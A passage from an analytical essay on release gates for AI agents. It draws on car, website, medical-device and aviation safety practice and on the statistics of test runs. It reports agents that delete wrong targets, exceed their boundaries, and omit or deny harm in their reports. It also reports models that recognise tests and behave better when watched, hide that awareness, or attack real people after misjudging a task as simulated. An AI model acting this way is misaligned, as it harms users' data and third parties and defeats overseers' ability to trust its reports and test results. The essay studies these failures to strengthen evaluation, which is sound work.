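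The parallel is limited because an agent's user writes part of the specification with each request. A carmaker writes the specification before the car goes on sale, and once its engineers find that a road sign is missing from it, they can fix the gap in every car. An agent's developer can't fill the gaps in users' requests in advance, so it can only test whether the agent notices them.

ISO 21448 offers a good order of work. The company specifies what the function should do, identifies the hazards, and sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It then looks for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, changes the design, and tests the result in known hazardous scenarios and in ones nobody has yet identified. Finally, it evaluates the function, recommends whether to release it, and continues monitoring once customers use it.

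Setting the criteria before testing forces the company to state what it would accept. It can take an accident rate from traffic statistics, or compare the fault with something drivers already cope with. For example, engineers might compare a lane-keeping system's mistaken intervention with a gust of side wind to limit how hard the system can pull the car off course. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a slip that users often make and correct themselves, such as moving a file to the wrong folder. That comparison would justify tolerating some misplaced files, but not permanent deletions.

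The company must also plan for foreseeable misuse. A driver who falls asleep while supervising an assisted-driving system is misusing it, but the carmaker should foresee this and take measures to prevent or detect it. Approving an agent's commands out of habit is just as foreseeable, so by this standard a developer could not blame a deletion entirely on the engineer who approved it.

ISO standards don't give anyone the legal power to refuse a release. In the European Union, a public authority has to approve a new type of car before sale. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall later.

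### Operational design domains

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to function, such as certain roads, times of day, weather or speeds. Only a fully automated car, at the highest of the six levels of driving automation (0 to 5), has an unlimited domain. When a trip can't be completed, a driver or the system should bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside.

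An approval for an agent could work the same way. It might cover reversible changes to staging systems, in a named harness, while someone is available to answer questions. Outside these conditions, the agent would have to stop and leave everything recoverable. But stopping can be dangerous too, as when a car stops in a fast lane or an agent halts halfway through moving a database and leaves the service down. Testers therefore need to check the state the agent leaves the system in when it stops.

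The boundary must also be enforceable. A car can check its position on a map before it lets the driver turn on a motorway function, and a harness can withhold production credentials or block irreversible commands. But a harness can't easily enforce a rule that the agent may act only on clear instructions, because an agent that misses an ambiguity will proceed as if the instructions were clear. Approved conditions should therefore refer to permissions, systems and types of action, which software can check. The tests should cover whether the agent recognises unclear instructions.

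### Online services

Companies that run websites decide whether to halt releases based on how the service has performed in use. They first set a target, such as having the service work 99.9% of the time over a month. The remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the failure the target allows, called the error budget.

The team can spend its budget on risky new releases as long as some of it remains. Under the example policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), if a service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. The team uses its own measurements to decide this, and any disagreement about them goes to the chief technology officer. No regulator is involved, but everyone agrees to the halt in advance, before they know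 whose release it will delay.

That advance agreement would be the most useful thing for AI developers to copy. A team that has used up its error budget doesn't have to argue for each delay based only on unease, which was all OpenAI's testers had before the GPT-4o update.

The budget would need changes to suit an agent. It treats every minute of failure as interchangeable, which is reasonable for an outage because the service usually works again afterwards. An agent that performs 50,000 tasks a month with a budget of 0.1% could take 50 wrong actions. The budget would count 50 deleted databases the same as 50 needless renamings, although the deletions would ruin customers and the renamings would only annoy them. A developer could use a budget for mistakes that users can reverse and stop deployment at the first confirmed case of serious, irreversible loss.

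Outages are also easier to count than misreadings. A monitoring system can check every minute whether a website responds, but if an agent misreads a request and deletes a file, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs that file. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes omit or deny the harm in their final messages, so a developer that relied on those messages could undercount failures and wrongly conclude that it was within its budget.

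Freezing releases works for websites because changes to the service cause many outages. If the agent already in use is unreliable, a freeze would keep it in use and delay its replacement. When an agent exceeds its error budget, it would be better to restore the previous version or restrict what the current one may do.

### Medical software

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and may need permission again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This makes it hard to retrain a device's software regularly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

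In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The maker could commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a specified set of scans. If the new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The FDA can refuse to approve the plan, and a change outside it may need a new application.

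Such plans would suit an agent gate, because developers often change the harness or permissions that a pass covers. Repeating the full assessment after every edit to the system prompt would be wasteful, but accepting every edit without tests would make the original pass meaningless. A developer could agree in advance to rerun the matched cases after editing the prompt, and to add new cases to that rerun after adding a tool.

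A new base model is harder to fit into a plan. Retraining the stroke program should affect one task, and its maker can measure the result. A new general model may ask better questions about databases and worse ones about payments, and nobody can list all the differences beforehand. IEC's draft has a suitable rule for larger changes. It requires analyzing how the change could affect safety, then returning to whichever stage of the process the change calls into question. For a new base model, that would usually mean repeating the whole assessment.

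### Testing the analogy

Severity classes should carry over well because they depend on the consequences of a mistake, which people can judge without understanding the model. Deleting a temporary file that the user can restore is minor. Losing a colleague's work for a day is more serious, and destroying a customer's only copy of its records is worse still. The same agent can belong in all three classes, depending on its permissions. Approved conditions, change control and agreed release stops also work without an understanding of how the model reaches its decisions.

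Engineers can estimate how often a component such as a valve fails from records of many similar ones, and then combine the rates. If a valve and its backup each fail independently one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million. A developer can't multiply failure rates this way when a second copy of the model checks each deletion, because the copy has the same weights and may well misread "old" in the same way.

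Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so using a different company's model helps less than it seems. Under IEC's draft, protective systems count as independent only if they use different approaches and technologies and share no parts whose failure could disable them all, or if an analysis shows that they are independent enough. A 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect comes much closer to meeting this standard than a second model does, because it works however the agent interprets the request.

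AI agents also mostly lack stable specifications. The FAA expects engineers to establish that their requirements are complete and correct, and then verify that the design meets them, which assumes that the requirements last. An agent's developer can write some lasting requirements, such as never using credentials from an unrelated file, but the database an engineer wants the agent to use will change from one request to the next.

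Engineers also can't inspect a language model the way they inspect ordinary code. A reviewer of aircraft software can find the lines that carry out a requirement and check the tests that cover them, but no line in a language model makes it ask which database the user meant when two match. Researchers can study some of a model's internal workings, but they can't yet trace such a requirement through the whole model. Evidence of a careful process is therefore weaker for a language model than for aircraft software, because careful people can train a model that behaves in ways they did not intend.

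Much of the harness, by contrast, is ordinary software. Engineers can specify that it must delay deletions, keep staging and production credentials separate, and store backups elsewhere, and they can then check the code. The older methods therefore apply to a large part of the system that customers use. This is a reason to move safeguards out of the model wherever possible and to limit behavioural tests to the decisions still left to the model.

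### Whether AI should meet such standards

Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should learn from these industries. Certification in aviation, nuclear power and carmaking assesses whether a system behaves consistently, degrades predictably under stress and limits the severity of its failures, whereas AI benchmarks mostly report average success. They cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. If companies want agents to do consequential work, it seems reasonable to ask them for the kind of evidence that suppliers of other consequential systems provide.

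*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that emerging practices for the most advanced AI are often misaligned with established risk management, and may even undermine it. Under established practice, an organisation defines the system's intended use and decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. A developer reverses part of that order if it compares a new model with its predecessor and only then decides whether the result is good enough.

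Ziosi and colleagues do not suggest, however, that the old standards would fit as they are. Most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones, and scientists still disagree about basic questions. The paper therefore separates problems that need more research from those where developers have departed from established practice or failed to do what everyone agrees on. The lack of a pass mark for handling unclear instructions seems to belong partly to the first group, since there is no settled way to measure this, and partly to the second, since setting acceptance criteria beforehand needs no new science.

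The case against borrowing engineering terms is that they suggest evidence AI developers don't have. A customer who reads that an agent meets "SIL 4" or an "aviation-grade" target will assume that someone has analysed the hazards, shown that the safeguards are independent, and submitted the work to an assessor or regulator, as those terms imply in their own industries. The developer might only have run a few thousand simulated tasks, which is far too few to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The confusion over the SIL 4 figure shows how easily even careful writers drop a number's unit and conditions when they use it in another field.

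Numbers borrowed from these industries could also make the evidence for an agent look stronger than the evidence engineers have for their own systems. IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to calculate the chance that a design mistake will cause a failure, and the FAA relies on development assurance for complex software. If a developer cited these standards to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for its agent's judgement, neither would support the claim.

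This objection is persuasive about the numbers and labels, but much less so about the procedures. Even with imperfect measurements, each of these procedures would improve a release decision: ranking mistakes by severity, setting the acceptable rate before the test, limiting approval to stated conditions, and letting someone outside the product team recommend rejection. The developer can then report plainly, for example, how many test runs involving irreversible deletion removed the wrong target, and which model, harness and permissions it used. Customers could weigh that result against the value of their data, which an integrity level taken from a chemical plant would not help them do.

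## How many test runs a pass mark needs

To show that its agent mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 unclear requests, a developer needs 2,995 independent test runs without a failure. That is practical for many kinds of task. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million failure-free runs, and testing cannot establish the rates required in aviation. These run requirements largely determine which pass marks a gate can use.

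### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of completing 520 runs without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, is that size, so a clean record on a test as large as AdvBench is weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

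Testers usually rule out a failure rate if an agent with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper limit. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 clean runs, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 clean runs, below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many runs.

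The chance that an agent with a clean record is good enough depends partly on how many of the agents tested are bad, so it can be well below 95%. Suppose developers submit 100 agents to the 2,995-run test. Ninety of them fail once in 1,000 runs, right at the limit, and ten fail once in 10,000. On average, 4.5 of the worse agents and 7.4 of the better ones will pass, so 38% of the agents that pass are from the worse group.

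Kaur shows how to account for this when choosing the number of runs. For example, a regulator might think, before testing, that an agent is equally likely to fail 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000, and that releasing the worse agent would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. That regulator should ask for 9,204 clean runs, about three times the usual number.

Retakes also weaken the test. An agent right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer that submitted 14 trivially different versions would have a better than even chance of getting one through. A gate should therefore count every attempt, including any the developer makes in private before the official one.

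### Good agents that fail the test

A test that allows no failures also rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

Testers can reduce these false rejections by allowing a failure or two in a longer test. In the table below, every test gives an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 a 5% chance of passing:

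| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

Allowing two failures roughly doubles the number of runs needed, but nearly every agent with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit then passes. An agent with a failure rate half the limit still usually fails, so developers would have to aim well below the published limit, and a regulator should take this into account when choosing it.

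Before they start, testers have to fix the number of failures they will allow. If they ran the 2,995-run test, saw one failure and carried on to 4,740 runs under the more lenient rule, an agent at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Rejecting a bad agent takes far fewer runs. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the combination of model and harness with the lowest violation rate still violated a boundary in 27% of runs. An agent with that failure rate would have only a 4% chance of completing ten independent runs without a violation, so testers could stop very early.

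A rule that required each model to improve on its predecessor would need more test runs than a fixed limit. According to Kaur, a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 runs without a failure are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%. OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks was easily large enough for this comparison, but many developers' tests would not be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. This makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

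### Why related prompts count for less

The calculations so far assume independent runs, but test designers often write many versions of one case. UnderSpecBench, for example, has 2,208 prompts in 69 families of 32. An agent that takes "old" to mean "created first" will probably make that mistake in several versions of the same request, so 32 results from one family are much less informative than 32 results from unrelated tasks.

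The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. UnderSpecBench has 32 runs in each family. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor would be 1 + 31 × 0.3, or 10.3, and the 2,208 runs would carry about as much information as 214 independent ones.

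If an agent had a perfect record on the benchmark, treating the runs as independent would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 737. The corrected count of 214 runs would put it at 1 in 72. Kaur warns that using the corrected count in the formula for independent runs is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate. With the same ρ, that model gives a limit of about 1 in 156, so by either method the perfect record would be much weaker evidence of reliability than it looked.

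Studies of other tasks suggest that 0.3 is plausible, but that the true value could be very different:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones.
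- Miller found that grouping made the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty, three times as large on one reading test but only 10% larger on another.

Testers should therefore estimate the correlation, ρ, from their own results. Rerunning the same cases can't make up for it, because a family provides no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, however many versions it has. If ρ is 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent runs per family, or 230 for all 69 families.

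Adding families helps much more than adding prompts to each family. By the same rough correction, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 32 prompts per family would take about 960 families and 30,800 clean runs. With four prompts per family, it would take about 1,420 families but only 5,700 clean runs. Running the staging request 2,995 times would only show how the agent handles that request.

A published result also has to state what it counts. Kaur's example is an early Anthropic report in which 4 of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to produce a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of these were harmful. A customer could therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

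### Weighting by use and by severity

An agent's overall failure rate depends on the work people give it. It is the average of the agent's failure rates on each kind of task, weighted by that kind's share of real use. UnderSpecBench reports over-scope rates of 14.4% for tasks such as closing issues and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. At those rates, a company whose unclear requests were 90% issue management and 10% infrastructure could expect an overall rate of about 21%. If the shares were reversed, it would be about 71%. The benchmark gives every task family the same number of prompts, which is unlikely to match any customer's work.

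Setting a separate limit for each kind of work avoids the problem, but it multiplies the number of runs and the false rejections. UnderSpecBench covers nine kinds. An agent that failed once in 10,000 runs on each kind would have only a 7% chance of passing nine separate 2,995-run tests. Using longer tests that each allow two failures would raise this to 79%, but would take nearly 57,000 runs in total. A developer could reasonably save money by testing only the kinds of work it wants approval for.

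Testing can be more efficient when testers put most of their effort into difficult cases, where they expect failures. Suppose that requests with two plausible targets make up 1% of an agent's unclear requests. If 299 runs without a failure show that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of these requests, then failures on them make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all unclear requests. The other 99% still need their own test.

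Kaur adds that a difficult test is informative only if good agents do better on it than bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a testing campaign provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single campaign that provokes no harm is then as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the campaign provoked harm from 90% of safe models too, its result would be worthless. Testers can check whether a test separates good agents from bad ones by including an agent they already know to be careless.

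A severity-weighted average, such as the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues, can hide a rare disaster, and a test may miss it entirely. Suppose one agent puts a file in the wrong folder once in 100 tasks, costing its user $10 each time. Another destroys a customer's only records once in a million tasks, costing $100,000. Both cause an average loss of ten cents per task.

A test would make the dangerous agent look better. In 3,000 runs, the first agent would misplace about 30 files, while the second would have a 99.7% chance of doing nothing wrong and so showing an average loss of zero. Weighting failures by severity can't solve this, because there would be no failure to weight. If testers can't run enough tests to support a separate limit for irreversible losses, the agent shouldn't have the power to cause such losses on its own.

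### From a rate to a number of failures

Whether 1 in 1,000 is a good failure rate depends on how often people use the agent. If customers give it a million unclear tasks a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. At a rate of 1 in a million, it will still fail about once a day. A company that gives the same agent 20 unclear tasks a day can expect one failure every 50 days at 1 in 1,000, and one every 137 years at 1 in a million.

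The company might accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if most failures are easy to undo. The developer, or a regulator responsible for everyone the agent affects, has to consider the total number of failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent doing a million unclear tasks a day will cause less than one disaster a year, a developer would need more than a billion test runs without a disaster.

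Aviation's targets also look less extreme when set against the total hours a fleet flies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider this target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but it is difficult to show that software meets it.

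### The 1993 arguments about the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a demonstration would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

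They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, but on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

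The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

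Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that change with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further time t after running for t₀ without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that a system with 1,000 clean hours will run for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the observer should give even odds that an agent with 2,995 clean runs will fail within the next 2,995. If customers gave the agent a million unclear tasks a day, it would complete that many runs in just over four minutes.

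Evidence other than testing can improve those odds, but not by enough. A developer might argue that its previous models were all reliable. Starting from no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five reliable models would therefore give a chance of 6/7, or 86%, that the next one is also reliable, if it is similar to them.

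These arguments apply only to extremely low failure rates. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had credited them with a fixed numerical limit they had never proposed. How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, and cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible. Once a test is long enough, though, more of the doubt comes from the test software and the program that decides whether each result is correct. For example, three million clean runs are no evidence that the backups have survived if that program never checks them.

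Butler and Finelli also identified an exception. Testing against very strict targets may be practical if a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can run it quickly. For example, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of more than a million years. This exception could apply to some AI agents. An agent inside one small company may get only a few unclear requests a day, and testers can run thousands of copies in parallel. But a single run can take an hour or more, and a popular agent receives requests constantly.

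### What an AI gate can afford

Recent benchmarks give a rough idea of the cost. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance tasks, estimates that 200 short runs with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $57 at list prices, or 29 cents each. In *Video2World* (2026), in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per task and Claude Opus 5 about $14. The much longer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cost an average of $48.40 and took 94 minutes. At those prices, the clean runs alone would cost:

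| Limit to demonstrate | Clean runs | Short tasks (29 cents) | Medium tasks ($6) | Long tasks ($48.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $85 | $1,800 | $14,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $850 | $18,000 | $145,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $8,500 | $180,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $85,000 | $1.8 million | $14.5 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | $850,000 | $18 million | $145 million |

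A leading AI company could pay for most of these, and open models can cost much less to run. But shortcuts that suit ordinary benchmarks may not suit a gate. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting a run's outcome before the run ends. Testers could safely stop a run once the agent had deleted the wrong database, but predicting a success would be risky because the agent might still delete it in the last step.

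The larger obstacle is writing enough different cases. If one expert could prepare and check one family a day, 2,995 families would take about 12 working years. A team could do that, especially with AI models drafting the cases, but three million families would not be feasible. If a program generated them from a few templates, they would be related and would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent families. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible. That many trials would support a limit of about 1 in 33,000.

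A limit of 1 in 100 is therefore practical for almost any agent, and 1 in 1,000 for the more serious mistakes. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may be feasible for short, narrow tasks with many natural variations, such as choosing which file to delete. A developer couldn't show by testing that an agent meets a much stricter limit.

Even these limits may be too ambitious at first, given how often the agents in UnderSpecBench violated boundaries. A regulator could begin with a limit of 5%, which takes 59 runs with no failures at 95% confidence, and tighten it as agents improved. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, gives the numbers for the same limit at a lower confidence level of 90%: 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

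For irreversible losses, safeguards outside the model can make up some of the difference. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow claims of a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so stricter targets required a separate safety mechanism. Suppose testing shows that an agent deletes the wrong database in fewer than 1 in 1,000 unclear requests, and a 48-hour delay lets the owner rescue 99 out of 100 of those databases. Permanent losses would then occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 unclear requests. The developer would still need evidence for the rescue rate, including for databases that nobody checks for a week at a time.

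## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A run of 2,995 tests without a failure supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate under test conditions. Customers can expect the same limit only if the agent handles their requests as it handled the test cases and the testers scored those cases correctly.

### Models that suspect a test

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

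Suspicion of a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Anthropic looks for an effect by examining the model's internal activity during its audits. A judge model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Setting a pass mark requires knowing the direction and size of that effect, but the LessWrong user cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that the company estimates neither.

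Most evidence on how behaviour differs between tests and use suggests that models behave better in tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when a model's awareness of being tested was removed and decreased when it was added. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

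Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

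On the most pessimistic view, a clean run counts as evidence only if the model did not suspect a test. If it suspected one in 96% of 2,995 clean runs, only about 120 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40. This view is probably too harsh, since many suspicious models would have behaved the same way anyway, but we can't know by how much without measuring how suspicion changes behaviour.

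Sorting test runs by whether the model wrote that it was being tested is unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. Newer models can also do more thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

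It would be better to vary the model's suspicion that it is being tested, by running each case as written and then again with a sentence saying that the session is a test. If boundary violations fell sharply, the original score would depend on what the model believed, and its behaviour in real use might be worse than in the original test. If nothing changed, the model might behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it might already have been sure that it was. To find out which, testers would also have to make the case look less like a test.

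### Whether routine tasks look like tests

A request to remove an old staging database seems less likely to make a model suspect a test than a contrived dilemma in which it discovers that its owners plan to delete it. A summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, supports this. The model clearly voiced awareness of being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios, or in ones designed to hint at a test.

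In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could easily recognise routine tests. They gave the model records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Depending on the type of test, it labelled 98.9–100% of test records as evaluations, including those from ordinary coding tasks and maths questions, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning referred to obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

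A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations, and the researchers detected no such reasoning in capability tests. A routine underspecified task may therefore provoke less suspicion than a dilemma does. However, none of these tests was designed to measure how a model handles unclear instructions, and newer models are more suspicious than GPT-5.2.

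An agent that thinks a routine task is an exam of its ability might also behave worse than it would in use. Exam questions have answers, and there is usually nobody to consult, so the agent might guess where it would have asked a real engineer. Awareness of being tested therefore may not always improve scores on tests of ambiguity.

UnderSpecBench shows how hard it is to remove the cues. Ji and colleagues gave agents real tools, such as Git, where they could, and built imitations of larger services that reproduced the originals' options and error messages. But the agents worked in a container with restricted network access. The researchers also wrote only one instruction in each family by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases into it, which can leave wording that no engineer would use.

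Testers can check how realistic their cases are by mixing them with records of real work and asking a model to pick out the tests. They need to control for which model wrote the replies. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that how likely a model was to judge a conversation a test depended partly on which company's model had generated it, even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. It recommends taking the real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

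### Errors in the answer key

An agent that behaves identically in tests and in use can still get the wrong score if the test tasks contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's airline tasks because of errors, some of which were ambiguous specifications. The benchmark's designers had tried to remove ambiguity, so careful people can miss it in their own work.

Such errors matter more as the pass mark gets stricter. Suppose the answer key marks correct behaviour as a failure in one case in 100. A perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of passing 299 different cases without a recorded failure, the same as a correctly marked agent that fails 1% of the time. To support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, testers would need far fewer than one such error per 1,000 cases.

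Reviewers should therefore examine every recorded failure, which is practical because a good agent has few. But checking only failures would favour the developer, since a wrong answer key can also pass an agent that deleted the wrong database. Reviewers should also check a random sample of passes, without knowing which model produced them. If the key was wrong because the instruction had two reasonable readings, they can move the task to the ambiguous set and require the agent to ask.

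### Simulated users

Simulated users usually answer the agent's question directly, but a busy engineer may reply "the old one, obviously", answer "yes" to a question with two options, or not reply until the next morning.

An agent's error rate can be much higher in use than in the test. Suppose two databases fit a deletion request equally well. If the simulated user always names the right one, an agent that asks and follows the answer never deletes the wrong one and gets a perfect score. But if real users' replies make clear which database they mean only 70% of the time, and the agent guesses when they don't, it will delete the wrong one in 15% of cases.

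Testers can make the simulated user less helpful by having it give vague replies, stay silent or correct its earlier answers. They should base how often each occurs on logs of real sessions where possible. After a vague reply, the agent should ask a narrower question or stop, so the test must continue past the agent's first question to check this.

### Automated judges

UnderSpecBench's judge model agreed with a human reviewer on 85 of 100 messages, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

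A 15% error rate would matter for some of the benchmark's comparisons. About half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 runs ended without action, so the judge could have misclassified nearly eight in every 100 runs. That is more than the gap of about six percentage points between how often the model asked questions in the Claude Code harness and in OpenCode. The gap of about 21 points between harnesses for Codex-5.1-mini is too large for such errors to explain. A program checks for boundary violations, so the judge's errors don't affect those rates. A gate should base its pass mark on program-checked results wherever it can.

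Rare failures are especially hard for an automated judge to measure. Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If an agent really fails once in 1,000 runs, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flags will be false. People can correct this by reviewing the flags, but they also need to search some unflagged runs for failures the judge missed. AISI did a similar check on a monitor for cheating by running it on examples that people had already identified, and it still treats its figures as lower bounds.

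How well tests predict some failures also depends on what the judge can see. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll compared judges that could read a model's private reasoning with judges that saw only its tool calls and final answers. Without the reasoning, the average error in predicted failure rates rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An agent conceals uncertainty when, for example, it guesses which database to delete and reports the job as routine. Outside testers who can't read the reasoning should therefore judge what the agent did instead of what it seemed to believe.

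### Training to pass

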